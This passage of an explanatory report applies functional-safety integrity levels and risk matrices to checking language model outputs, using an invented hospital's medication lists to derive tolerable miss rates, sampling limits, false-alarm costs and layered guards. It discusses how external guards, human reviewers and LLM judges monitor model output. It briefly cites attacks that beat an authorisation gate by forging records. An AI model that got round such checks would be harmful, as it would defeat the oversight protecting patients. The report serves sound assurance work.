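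The guidance gives two hypothetical examples. In one, a model predicts which participants in a drug trial are at low risk of a life-threatening reaction and can go home after their dose. Influence is high because nothing else informs the decision, and consequence is also high, so model risk is high. In the other, a camera system checks how full each vial of an injectable drug is. A wrong volume would be serious, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch by other means, so influence is low and model risk is medium.

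The reduction in the second case may not be justified. A sample will probably reveal a filling machine that has drifted, but it will seldom include a single vial that the camera misjudged. A hospital that reads ten of its 200 medication lists each day could argue for the same reduction, but reading those ten would not make the other 190 patients safer that day.

The guidance was still a draft in mid-2026, according to the FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. Even if finalised, it would not apply to the hospital, because discharge lists are not evidence for a drug regulator, but the matrix is general enough to use by analogy.

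Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, propose the LLM Risk Assessment Framework for companies that use language models in engineering work. It has four levels of autonomy:

- assisted, where the model improves what the user wrote;
- guided, where it suggests and a person approves each change;
- supervised, where it works alone while people monitor it;
- fully automated, where its output takes effect without oversight.

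Combining the autonomy level with a low, medium or high impact gives a risk that is minimal, low, medium or high. A tool that suggests better wording for engineering requirements has guided autonomy and medium impact, so its risk is low. A high-risk tool needs extensive validation, a fallback and technical safeguards, with work similar to a safety case. Otten and colleagues link impact to severity in ISO 26262 and autonomy to controllability. They interpret exposure as how widely people use the model, but their matrix includes only impact and autonomy.

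Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *EnterpriseVal*, a scheme tried out in a bank, use five autonomy levels and four consequence tiers. Autonomy runs from A0, answering questions, through A1, drafting from sources with human edits, to A4, acting on other systems with review only afterwards. Consequence runs from C1, internal and reversible, to C4, which covers regulatory, customer or financial harm. (These codes are unrelated to the controllability ratings in ISO 26262.) A formula turns the two numbers into an evaluation intensity from E1 to E4:

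Intensity = (autonomy + consequence) ÷ 2, rounded up

E1 requires people to grade at least 100 units of output, such as sentences or cited passages. E2 adds repeated runs, a test of whether the graders agree, and decisions based on the pessimistic end of the uncertainty range. E3 adds a measure of how often the system succeeds at the same task four or more times in a row. E4 adds deliberate attacks, independent validation and monitoring after launch.

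The FDA has since sketched another grid for medical devices in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of August 2026 that is neither draft nor final guidance. One axis is the harm from relying on an incorrect output. The other is autonomy, which Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes as running from information that directs no action, to information that directs action, to supervised action, and finally to fully autonomous action. Autonomy alone does not determine the risk, since a system that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less dangerous than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA has not said how much scrutiny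 devices in each region of the grid would receive.

The European Union's AI Act mostly classifies systems by purpose or product type instead of scoring their risk. A system is high-risk if its purpose is on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage, with exceptions for narrow or preparatory tasks. It is also high-risk if it is, or protects, a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and logging. Ali and colleagues note that a 2026 amendment postponed these requirements to December 2027 for standalone systems. A deployer cannot take a system off the list by rating an accident as unlikely. However, the law classifies the whole system rather than each type of output, so it gives the hospital no reason to check medication lists more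 carefully than appointment letters.

### The medication list under each scheme

The table scores the list before the hospital adds any check of its own.

| Scheme | Ratings | Result | What the result governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 risk graph | One death, frequent exposure, sometimes avoidable, frequent event | SIL 2 | How dependable the check must be and how people develop it |
| ISO 26262 | S3, E4, C2 | ASIL C | How rigorously people develop the protection |
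| IEEE 1012 | Catastrophic, reasonable | Level 4 of 4 | Verification and validation tasks |
| FDA draft guidance, by analogy | High influence, high consequence | High | Evidence that the model suits its use |
| LLM Risk Assessment Framework | Fully automated, high impact | High, the top of four | Validation, fallback and oversight |
| EnterpriseVal | A1, C4 | E3 of 4 | Testing of the whole system |
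| FDA discussion paper | Information that directs action, severe harm | No level defined | Undecided |
| EU AI Act | Purpose not on the list | High-risk only if the software is a medical device that needs outside assessment | Legal duties |

The levels govern different things, so the results contradict each other less than they seem to. E3 is an amount of testing, and no rule converts it into a SIL. Only the SIL sets a maximum probability that the check will fail, so a hospital that used any of the other schemes would still have to decide how many errors its check is allowed to miss.

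Most of the real disagreement comes from human review. Suppose a pharmacist compares every list with the drug chart. Under the FDA's draft guidance, model influence falls to low and model risk to medium. In the LLM Risk Assessment Framework, the use becomes "guided", and the risk probably falls to medium too. But the hospital wants the level so it can decide how good the pharmacist's check has to be. If it counts the check when setting the level, the level drops, and the lower level then justifies a less thorough check. Functional safety avoids this circularity by rating the risk as if the protection were absent.

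EnterpriseVal has the same problem, because its definition of A1 already includes human edits. If nobody edits the lists, the nearest level is A4, and the intensity rises from E3 to E4. EnterpriseVal does treat a person in the loop as a component whose performance evaluators must measure, by planting errors and counting how many the reviewer finds. But its formula gives the same intensity however many the reviewer finds.

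### Whether anyone would notice the error

A driver whose car pulls to the left feels it through the wheel and steers back. The controllability rating depends on this kind of signal, which a wrong medication list often doesn't give. "Methotrexate 10 mg daily" reads as fluently as "methotrexate 10 mg weekly", and nothing in the list shows that a drug is missing.

Otten and colleagues link autonomy to controllability and define it by how far a person can intervene or correct the model. Being able to intervene is of little use to someone who does not know anything is wrong. They account for this better in one of their examples than in the definition. In the example, a system decides whether a law applies to a situation the user describes, and the user knows too little about the law to judge the answer. Otten and colleagues rate the system as fully automated, even though a person reads every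 answer. The medication list has the same rating in the table because most patients also know too little to judge it.

The FDA's discussion paper also considers who reads the output. According to the law firm WSGR, the same output may carry different risks for patients and professionals, or for generalists and specialists. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that functions for patients may need stronger controls because patients are less able to recognise errors. Crowell notes that the FDA is also considering whether advice to "talk to your doctor" makes an output less directive. The advice probably does not have that effect for a patient who sees no reason to doubt the list.

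An analyst could use the percentages in ISO 26262 to rate language model outputs more strictly, starting at C3 and moving to C2 only after a test in which people find at least 90% of planted errors under normal working conditions. The invented hospital has run no such test, so it should rate its list C3, which raises the list to ASIL D. The equivalent change on the risk graph gives SIL 3.

If a test later justifies C2, the hospital must not also count a pharmacist whose alertness lowered the level as the external check required at that level.

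### One model and many patients

The exposure ratings in both standards describe a person near a machine or a driver in a car, and do not depend on how many machines the manufacturer sold. If 500 hospitals like the invented one bought the same product, it would produce 2,000 wrong lists a day instead of four, but the list would still be at SIL 2 and ASIL C. E4 is already the highest exposure rating, so wider use could not raise it.

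This is reasonable for an individual patient, since the danger from one list does not depend on how many other people receive one. But a regulator or vendor is responsible for the total risk. Car makers have the same problem when a popular car has a design fault, and they handle it mainly through recalls, outside the ASIL. The total matters even more for language models because a vendor can change the model for every customer overnight. If an update makes the model confuse two drugs with similar names, patients in all 500 hospitals may receive the wrong one on the same morning.

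The risk graph accounts for such an event under consequence rather than exposure. An update that could kill several people belongs on the third consequence step, where the required levels are generally higher than for a single death. The practical course is to give the individual list and the update separate levels. A check on each list would protect against the hazard from an individual list. To protect against the hazard from an update, the vendor could run the new version on old cases before release and send it to a few hospitals first.

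### Misranked risks and unjustified levels

Sorting risks into a few categories loses information. The best-known critique of risk matrices is Tony Cox's "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?" (2008), summarised by Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner who uses them. Cox found that a matrix can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give the same rating to very different risks, and sometimes a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

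To see how the last error arises, suppose a matrix rates a class of documents high if at least 1% of them are wrong and each error adds at least 10 days in hospital. It rates the class medium if only one of these conditions is met.

| | Documents wrong | Days per error | Days per 100 documents | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 1.1% | 11 | 12 | High |
| Class B | 0.9% | 90 | 81 | Medium |

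Class B does nearly seven times as much harm but gets the lower rating, because its error rate is just below one boundary and the matrix doesn't account for how far the class exceeds the other boundary.

Cox also found that when frequent risks are mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Language model errors may well follow this pattern, as omissions and hallucinations did in the clinical notes that Asgari and colleagues graded.

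EnterpriseVal's formula has a similar problem because it averages autonomy and consequence, so a low score on one can offset a high score on the other. An agent that acts by itself on internal, reversible matters (A4, C1) gets E3, the same as the medication list. In the bank's pilot, a tool that drafted credit memos had a higher consequence tier than one that rewrote procedures, but rounding gave both E2.

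Criticism of integrity levels is older than language models. Redmill, in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, complained that the standards derive SILs in different ways and that none explains the concept satisfactorily, so people apply it inconsistently and incorrectly. The derivations have not converged much. For example, HSE's *A methodology for the assignment of safety integrity levels (SILs)* describes a separate method for machinery, from an annex to IEC 62061. Two analysts trained in different industries could therefore assign different SILs to the hospital's list, even if they agreed on the facts.

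*Software SILs*, an article in the SCSC Newsletter, argues that no technical basis connects the software techniques recommended at each SIL with the failure rate that the SIL implies. Developers may nevertheless follow the techniques and claim the rate. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-3, a standard on defining integrity levels, addresses this by making whoever defines a level responsible for justifying why meeting its requirements supports the claim attached to it.

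The AI schemes do not yet have that justification. Ali and colleagues present their framework as a proposal, and it does not show that a system tested at E3 causes less harm than one tested at E2. Otten and colleagues write that theirs needs further research to validate it. A hospital can use these schemes to decide where to check more closely, but a high grade does not prove that the checking is good enough.

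Risk matrices are still useful for deciding which outputs to check more closely. Julian Talbot defends them as an effective way to get timely results from a workshop, but warns that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu built a matrix for infections from tainted blood to test Cox's concern, and they accept that the method can help people discuss risks and separate high ones from low ones. For most deployers, the realistic alternative is to check every output equally.

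The invented hospital's choice is fairly easy on this view. Its model drafts 600 documents a day: 200 appointment letters, 200 narratives and 200 medication lists. If it divides ten hours of reviewers' time evenly, each document gets one minute. The risk graph sets no special requirements for a routine appointment letter, and ISO 26262 requires only ordinary quality management. If the hospital leaves the letters to an automatic comparison with the booking system and gives each narrative half a minute, each medication list gets two and a half minutes. To make that decision, the hospital only needs to rank the lists above the narratives and the narratives above the letters, so the decision would be the same at SIL 2 or SIL 3.

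## Calculating how many errors a check may miss

Spending two and a half minutes on each medication list is better than spending one minute, but a ranking cannot show whether it is enough. To find out, the hospital needs to know what share of wrong lists its check can miss before harm to patients exceeds what it will tolerate.

### From tolerable harm to a miss rate

A wrong output does harm only if the check misses it and the error then hurts someone. The expected harm is therefore a product of four quantities:

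Harms per year = outputs per year × error rate × probability that an uncaught error harms × miss rate

This slightly extends a formula that safety engineers already use. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, which reproduces an explanation from the IEC, multiplies the rate of demands by the average probability of failure on demand to get the rate of accidents. For a language model, outputs times error rate gives the rate of demands. The third quantity allows for the many errors that do no damage, for example because the patient notices them. Solving for the miss rate gives:

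Permitted miss rate = tolerable harms per year ÷ (outputs per year × error rate × probability that an uncaught error harms)

The calculation for the invented hospital needs two more figures, which are also invented. Suppose that 5% of uncaught errors cause serious harm, and that the hospital will tolerate one serious harm every ten years, or 0.1 a year.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
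| Lists per year | 200 × 365 | 73,000 |
| Wrong lists per year | 73,000 × 2% | 1,460 |
| Serious harms per year without a check | 1,460 × 5% | 73 |
| Risk reduction factor | 73 ÷ 0.1 | 730 |
| Permitted miss rate | 1 ÷ 730 | 0.137% |
| Errors the check may miss per year | 1,460 ÷ 730 | 2 |

The last row does not depend on the model. If one uncaught error in 20 does serious harm, two missed errors a year produce 0.1 serious harms, whether the model makes 1,460 errors or 146. But with 146 errors, the check could miss 1.37% of them, which is a much easier target. The hospital can reach the same level of safety with a better model or a better check, provided it has measured the model's error rate on its own patients.

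The 5% is the least certain figure, because the hospital can count wrong lists by comparing them with drug charts but can't let errors through to see how many patients they hurt. If the true figure were 1%, the check could miss 0.68% of errors, but if it were 20%, the check could miss only 0.034%. The formula also assumes that the check misses dangerous errors as often as harmless ones. A missing blood thinner is more dangerous than a misspelt drug name and harder to spot, so a low average miss rate could hide a high one for dangerous errors. It is safer to calculate the allowable miss rate for dangerous kinds of error separately.

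The permitted miss rate also shows how loose an integrity level is. The risk graph put the list at SIL 2, which allows any probability of failure from 0.1% to just under 1%. A check that missed 1% of errors would let through about 15 a year, and those errors would cause 0.73 serious harms, seven times the target.

### Why the two SIL tables disagree

The permitted miss rate of 1.37 × 10⁻³ falls within SIL 2 in the per-demand table, but that table is for functions needed at most once a year. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) classifies anything needed more often as high demand, which uses the table of dangerous failures per hour. The hospital's check faces four demands a day, so IEC 61508 requires the hourly table.

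Two misses a year is 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. SIL 1, the loosest level in the hourly table, requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ per hour, so the same requirement is now about 23 times too lax for any SIL. It still falls just short of SIL 1 if we count only the misses that cause serious harm, because 0.1 a year is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the hospital required SIL 2 from the hourly table, its check could miss only about one error in 167,000, which is stricter than SIL 4 in the per-demand table.

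The conflict arises because the hourly table describes a device that fails and stays failed. Imagine a guard on a machine that works for decades and then sticks. The next demand causes an accident, somebody notices, and an engineer repairs it. There is at most one accident per failure, however often the machine needs the guard. Analog Devices' *Why 'Hazardous Event Rate' Matters* gives an equation for this, taken from an IEC technical report:

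Accident rate = dangerous failure rate × (1 − e^(−demand rate × test interval ÷ 2))

The accident rate rises in proportion to the demand rate when demands are rare, but levels off at the device's own failure rate when they are frequent, because the bracket approaches 1. Analog Devices explains that the per-demand measure would be useless for frequent demands, since a SIL 1 function needed once an hour could allow an accident every shift. The two tables agree at about one demand per 10,000 hours, or roughly one a year.

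A check on text has no such ceiling. It can miss one wrong list, catch the next three and miss another, even when nothing has broken. Each wrong list is a new chance to miss, so twice as many errors mean twice as many misses. The per-demand figure therefore describes the check better, even though the standard assigns the check to the other table. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, ask their students why the boundary between the tables should be once a year, and note that the per-demand measure can also be used for part of the high-demand range.

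Even the per-demand table fits only loosely. The standard defines its probability as unavailability, the chance that the device is unable to respond when a demand comes. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* concludes that a program that is always running has an unavailability of zero, even if it answers some inputs wrongly. On that reading, a check that missed half of all wrong lists could still have an unavailability of zero. Fowler's broader reading also covers a function that operates but is ineffective, so those misses would count against the check. Because experts can read the definition so differently, the hospital would do better to write down "at most 0.137% of errors, or two a year" and leave the SIL out.

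A check on text can also break the way a valve does. Suppose the software that compares lists with drug charts loses its connection and passes everything. Four wrong lists then go out each day, which uses up the year's allowance in half a day. An accident is also unlikely to reveal the fault promptly, because a patient may fall ill at home a week later. The hospital therefore needs a second requirement, that no list goes out while the check is down.

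### Checking only some of the outputs

Reading a sample is the cheapest form of human review. If reviewers read a randomly chosen fraction *f* of the outputs and miss a share *m* of the errors in them, errors escape in two ways. A share 1 − *f* is in outputs that nobody reads, and a share *f* × *m* is in outputs that somebody reads without noticing. Together:

Share of errors that escapes = 1 − *f* + *fm* = 1 − *f*(1 − *m*)

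A reviewer who reads ten of the 200 lists each day and catches every error in them still lets 95% of all errors through, so serious harms fall from 73 a year to about 69.

| Lists read | Errors that escape if the reviewer misses none | If the reviewer misses 10% | Highest possible risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 95.5% | 1.05 |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 2 |
| 90% | 10% | 19% | 10 |
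| 100% | 0% | 10% | No limit from sampling |

The last column is 1 ÷ (1 − *f*), which no reviewer can improve on, however careful. To meet the hospital's target, even a perfect reviewer could leave only about 100 of the year's 73,000 lists unread. Spot checks therefore cannot meet any strict target, but they are still a good way to notice that a model has got worse.

Choosing the sample by risk helps, but the benefit is limited. If a fifth of the lists contain the most dangerous drugs and account for 80% of the expected harm, reading only those lists can reduce the harm by at most a factor of five. They are worth reading first, but the rest still need some check.

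The same formula applies to a check that reads every output but recognises only some kinds of error. Suppose 30% of the hospital's errors are overdoses, and a dose-limit rule catches all of them. A vendor may truthfully advertise the rule as 100% accurate on overdoses, but it lets the other 70% of errors through, so it reduces the number of errors by a factor of only 1.4.

### What false alarms cost

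A check that blocks every list misses no errors, so a target for misses means little without a limit on false alarms. For process plants, IEC 61511 requires the specification of each safety function to state the highest tolerable rate of spurious trips, which are activations when nothing is wrong (IEC, 2003).

Of the hospital's 200 daily lists, 196 are correct. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the check flags about ten of these and the four wrong ones, so someone must review about 14 lists. With a rate of 20%, that rises to about 43 lists, which at ten minutes each would take about seven of the reviewers' ten hours.

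The person who reviews the flagged lists is also part of the check. If the software flags every wrong list but the reviewer, used to false alarms, approves one in 100 of them, about 15 errors a year reach patients, seven times the allowance. A hospital that measures only the software's miss rate would not count these errors.

False alarms can do harm directly too. When a railway signalling system trips for no reason, Lundteigen and Rausand explain, staff direct the trains by hand for a while, and may let two trains onto the same section of track. A patient whose correct list is held up may go home and take the old tablets. At a false alarm rate of 5% the hospital would hold up 3,577 correct lists a year. If only one such delay in 10,000 led to serious harm, that would make 0.36 harms a year, more than three times the target before the check has missed a single error. So the formula needs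 another term:

Harms per year from false alarms = correct outputs per year × false alarm rate × probability that holding one back harms

IEC also asks designers to identify states that are safe one at a time but dangerous together, such as several vessels venting into the same emergency tank. Holding back one list for the pharmacist is usually harmless, but holding back 40 at five o'clock on a Friday is not, because the pharmacist will either rush them or send patients home without their lists.

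### Adding up layers of protection

Few hospitals would rely on a single check to catch 99.86% of errors. Process plants face similar demands and usually divide them among several protections, using a method called layer of protection analysis. *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reproduces a draft annex to IEC 61511 describing the method. The team takes an accident from the hazard study, estimates how often its cause occurs, and multiplies that frequency by the probability that each protection fails. If the result is above the company's limit, the team must add a safety function to bring it down to the limit, and the reduction required determines the function's SIL.

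The annex works through an example of a reactor that overheats when it loses cooling water, which could rupture a column and start a fire. The plant had lost cooling water once in 15 years, and the team cautiously assumed once in 10 years.

| Protection | Probability that it fails |
|---|---|
| Controls on sources of ignition | 0.1 |
| Temperature control loop, which shuts off the steam | 0.1 |
| Low-flow alarm, to which an operator responds | 0.1 |
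| Restricted access, which keeps people away | 0.1 |
| Relief valve | 0.01 |

The product is 10⁻⁷ a year. That already met the company's limit, but the team added a cheap shutdown function with a failure probability of 0.01, which brought the figure to 10⁻⁹. Nobody can check a rate of one fire in a billion years against experience. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Guidelines for Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers in Layers of Protection Analysis* describes the basic method as giving an order-of-magnitude estimate. The hospital should likewise treat its 0.137% as "about one in 1,000".

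A protection counts in the multiplication only if it cuts the risk at least tenfold and is available at least 90% of the time. It must also be specific, meaning designed to prevent or limit one particular hazardous event, and independent of the other layers. Finally, it must be dependable, with a design that considers both random and systematic failures, and auditable, so that people can test it regularly.

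Many of the safeguards deployers put around language models do not meet these conditions. A spot check of 5% fails the tenfold test. So does the dose-limit rule, if the event is "any wrong list". If the team gives overdoses their own row in the hazard table, the rule may qualify for that row but not for the others. The team must then add up the remaining risk over all rows, as the annex does for every event that could cause the same fire. A patient who might notice the error does not count as a layer either, because the 5% chance of harm already accounts for that.

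The annex lists typical failure probabilities for people: 0.01 for a trained person without stress, 0.1 for an operator responding to an alarm, and 0.5 to 1 for someone under stress. Suppose the hospital assigns a miss probability of 0.1 to software that compares the list with the drug chart and 0.01 to a pharmacist who then reads it. Multiplying these gives 0.001, so about 1.5 errors a year get through, which is within the allowance of two. If the pharmacist is under stress and misses half, 73 errors get through, about 36 times the allowance. Because the result depends so heavily on the pharmacist's assumed working conditions, the calculation needs measured miss rates rather than typical ones. Multiplying the rates also gives the wrong result if the software and the pharmacist tend to miss the same errors.

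### The limit on credit for the ordinary controls

The reactor's temperature loop belongs to the plant's ordinary control system. Production staff had never known it to fail, but the team gave it a failure probability of 0.1 because the annex allows no lower figure. IEC states that anyone who claims a risk reduction of more than ten for the ordinary control system must design that system to the safety standard. A discussion of the rule on Kenexis's functional safety podcast adds that one accident scenario may include at most two items from the ordinary control system, and that a standby controller does not count as redundancy.

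The annex then considers a second cause, a failure of the steam control loop. This time the team does not count the ordinary control system as a protection, because it cannot be relied on to correct its own failure. Before the shutdown function is added, the estimated frequency of a fire rises tenfold to 10⁻⁶ a year.

A language model that rereads its own draft is like that loop. The model caused the error, so by the annex's logic its second reading gets no credit, even if it catches some mistakes in practice. Any benefit should be counted in the measured error rate instead. There is a better case for crediting a separate model from another vendor, but nobody has built it to a safety standard, so the credit would be a factor of ten at most. The hospital would still need a factor of 73 from something else.

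### Resting the case on a guard

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), computer scientists who work on assurance, reach a similar position in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Assurance means justifying a claim that a system will fail no more often than a stated limit. They argue that for AI, this justification should rest on guards around the model and rely little or not at all on the model itself.

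They argue that testing alone is weak evidence of safety. If all we know about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failing, the odds that it will run as long again are about even. Showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours this way would take about a billion hours of testing. Aircraft makers support such a claim by examining the design closely enough to be confident that it contains few or no faults, and then testing it. Training a neural network does not produce a design that anyone can examine in this way, but an engineer can specify and examine a simple guard. For example, an AI may fly an unmanned aircraft in any way if a conventional navigation system can detect when the aircraft is about to leave its permitted airspace and take over. The safety claim is then about the navigation system, so it holds even if the AI performs poorly.

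Better models weaken this argument less than one might expect. Bloomfield and Rushby compare two systems that each fail seriously once in a million demands. One has 100 faults, each of which appears once in 100 million demands. The other has 100,000 faults, each a thousand times rarer. After a billion demands, the first system's developers have seen every fault and can fix it, while the second's have seen only 1% of theirs. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that language models resemble the second system, so that minor errors will become rarer without a matching fall in serious ones. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it is a reason to keep the guard when a new model makes fewer errors in its first month. They worry that developers will instead replace external checks with guardrails inside the model, which share its mistakes about the world.

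A guard needs accurate information about the situation it monitors. In a self-driving car, it must detect pedestrians, and doing that well requires machine learning, which brings back the original problem. In Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car detected a woman walking her bicycle 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard relying on the same perception system would have had the same errors. A guard without machine learning can brake for any obstacle, but it will often brake too late or unnecessarily.

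Bloomfield and Rushby favour using both. Nuclear plants have an ordinary control system, a limitation system that steps in early, and a shutdown system that the safety claim depends on. The limitation system needs no strong proof because it is there to keep shutdowns rare. A second language model could likewise correct the hospital's drafts before the comparison with the drug chart. Fewer lists would then need a person's attention, and the hospital wouldn't have to prove how good the second model was, since every list would still be compared with the drug chart.

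Changing the task can also make a simple guard possible. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a driverless shuttle that runs on its own track, so it no longer has to recognise other traffic. The hospital could have the model put each drug, dose and frequency in a separate field instead of writing sentences. Ordinary software can compare those fields with an electronic drug chart, regardless of how the model produced them.

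### Text without a simple guard or a safe state

The obvious objection is that most text is not like this. To check the sentence "the chest pain was probably muscular", a guard needs the ward notes, an understanding of what they mean, and some medical knowledge, which is about what the model needed to write it. A guard as complicated as the model is no easier to trust, which removes most of the reason for having one. Bloomfield and Rushby concede much of this. They expect external guards to provide only weak assurance for general-purpose models, partly because a guard often can't know the context. For example, a model asked to polish an essay may be helping someone write in a second language or helping a student cheat, and the text can be identical in both cases.

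They suggest, however, that "weak" assurance might correspond to a failure rate of about one in 1,000, though they call the figures speculative. The medication list needs roughly that rate, while an aircraft needs one a million times lower. For many kinds of text, then, the required level is achievable in principle, but nobody has shown that a particular guard achieves it.

A person can serve as the guard where software can't. But Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people tend either to ignore an automated system or to trust it completely, and that they hold on to a mistaken understanding of a situation. In the Kegworth air crash of 1989, the pilots shut down the healthy engine and kept to their diagnosis although several instruments indicated that the fault was in the other engine.

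The lack of a safe state is the harder part of the objection to answer. IEC requires designers to define one for every safety function, and for a train or a reactor it is usually a stop. For text, the only stop is to withhold it. That is safe when the reader can wait or has another source, such as a hospital pharmacist who can still write a list by hand. With a false alarm rate of 5%, someone would have to correct or release about 14 lists a day, so the safe state exists only as long as the hospital employs someone with the time and skill to do it. If the hospital cuts those posts because the model writes the lists, it also removes the safe state. A chatbot that answers someone with chest pain at three in the morning has no pharmacist to take over, and the least bad replacement for a blocked answer is probably a fixed message with the emergency number.

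Some harm can also be prevented after the check misses an error. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend planning for recovery where some failures are tolerable. For example, a hospital that compares yesterday's lists with the pharmacy's records each morning can phone a patient before the third wrong tablet. The calls don't change the miss rate, but they lower the chance that a missed error harms a patient. If they halved that chance, from 5% to 2.5%, the check could miss four errors a year instead of two. The calls would not help a patient already poisoned by the first tablet.

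## How many errors checks and reviewers miss in practice

The hospital assumed that its comparison software would miss 10% of errors and an unstressed pharmacist 1%. Both values are plausible, but neither was measured. To measure a miss rate, researchers plant errors in sound documents, or collect errors that people have already noticed, and count how many the check misses. To measure a false alarm rate, they run the check on outputs they believe to be correct. Many studies report only the miss rate.

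The errors a check can find depend largely on the basis for its verdict, which may be a written limit, a test run, a trusted record, a proof, another model's opinion or a person's judgement.

### Rules about format and range

A format or range rule needs only the output and a list of limits. It can catch a missing field, an unknown unit or a dose above the maximum, but not a wrong value that looks normal, such as the wrong drug at its usual dose. As with the hospital's dose-limit rule, its overall miss rate is the share of errors it does not cover. A vendor cannot know that share before seeing the errors in a particular deployment.

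A well-chosen rule can still find errors that people overlook. In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) had an LLM diagnose 20 fictional patients, then applied a handwritten rule that checked whether each case contained enough information, such as lab results, for a firm diagnosis. After calibration, the rule flagged all three overconfident diagnoses and raised no false alarms. A human reviewer had marked one of the three as correct. Yin then replaced the rule with the Alvarado score, an established points system for suspected appendicitis. When some of the score's eight inputs were missing, the software gave a range instead of a single score. For one patient the range was 3 to 8, too wide to support any firm diagnosis. Three errors are too few to estimate a miss rate, but the example shows that a rule can check whether the evidence is sufficient without being given the right answer.

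### Running the output

A deployer can check code, calculations and database queries by running them on test cases with known answers. This misses faults that no test case triggers, and any misunderstanding shared by whoever wrote the tests and whoever wrote the code. The miss rate therefore depends on the particular set of tests, and no single rate applies to testing in general.

In Yin's experiments, an LLM's code passed the tests for all 164 problems in HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises. On a harder problem that Yin wrote, the tests missed an error that a type checker found, and the model fixed it in one round. A type checker looks for mismatched kinds of data without running the program. Tests that an LLM writes also need checking. Yin notes that Meta's TestGen-LLM filters the tests it generates before accepting them.

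### Why confirming what is present is not enough

One of Yin's mathematics problems asked for every value of *a* for which a function has a maximum of 3 on an interval. The correct answers were 0 and 2, but the model gave only 2. The verifier substituted 2 into the problem and passed the answer because it worked. It missed 0 because it tested only the values the model had proposed. Yin fixed this by having algebra software compute the complete set of solutions and compare it with the model's answer, which then failed.

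Yin generalises this in a scale called Verification Autonomy Levels, which grades a check by where its standard of correctness comes from and by what a pass guarantees.

| Level | Where the standard comes from | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | An LLM's own statement | Nothing |
| L1 | Rules taken from the text of the problem | The output fits the rules |
| L2 | An independent truth, such as a measured value or known answer | What is present is correct |
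| L3 | A formal system that can settle one property | Nothing is missing, for that property |
| L4 | A formal system that covers a whole domain | Nothing is missing, within that domain |
| L5 | A verifier for any property at all | Impossible in general |

A second LLM does not raise a check above L0, because its errors may have the same causes as the first one's. Yin also argues that checks on claims about the open world, such as a diagnosis, cannot rise above L2.

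The scale is one author's proposal from August 2026. LLM raters who applied it without seeing Yin's ratings agreed with those ratings only moderately, and no independent human raters have tried it. The scale gives no probability of failure, and Yin notes that an L2 check may be more accurate than an L3 one. But the distinction between confirming what is present and showing that nothing is missing follows from logic, not from the scale, and it explains much of what researchers have measured in LLM judges.

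### Comparison with a trusted record

Comparing the output with a record that people already rely on, such as a drug chart, booking system, scan or transcript, can reveal contradictions between the two. It can also reveal omissions, but only if the checker looks for each item of the record in the output. It cannot reveal errors in the record itself or show whether statements that the record doesn't cover are correct.

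*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review, describes a test on 898 reports flagged for confusing left and right. A commercial text tool was right on 36% of them. A generative AI prototype called ATARI was right on 97.4% using the text alone, and on 98.3% when it could also query the image. Because the test covered only flagged reports, these figures do not measure how many confusions went unflagged.

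A check that compares an action with a record is only as reliable as the record. Yin cites a gate that lets an AI agent act only if a record shows that the user or the platform authorised the action. In tests, the gate blocked every unauthorised action when the records were intact, but 8.8% of attacks succeeded when attackers forged 10% of the confirmation records.

Even records written by experts can be unreliable. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against transcripts of the same consultations. Researchers commonly use such notes as the correct answer when they score AI notes. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the averages for the two collections were 10.7 and 7.1 per note. A drug chart is probably more reliable than a free-text note, but a hospital that uses one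 as its standard should find out how often it is wrong.

### Formal proof

A proof checker uses a small program to check that each step in the proof of a precisely written statement follows from the one before. If the program accepts the proof, the statement follows from its assumptions, with a negligible chance that the program missed an invalid step. The program cannot check whether the statement expresses what the user meant.

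Yin's example is Safe, a system that checks an LLM's mathematical reasoning step by step in the proof language Lean. The LLM also writes the statements to be proved, and nothing checks them. If it leaves out a case when translating the question, Lean can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. The relevant miss rate is therefore the share of such errors missed by whoever compares the statement with the original question.

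Few everyday texts can be stated this precisely. One could prove that the entries in a medication list match those in the drug chart, but ordinary software can establish that by comparing them. Proof is probably more useful for showing that the comparison software handles every possible list correctly.

### A second language model as judge

An LLM judge receives the output, usually with the source material, and an instruction to look for errors. In principle it can find any kind of error, including kinds that nobody thought to write a rule for, but its measured miss rates range from a few per cent to nearly 100%.

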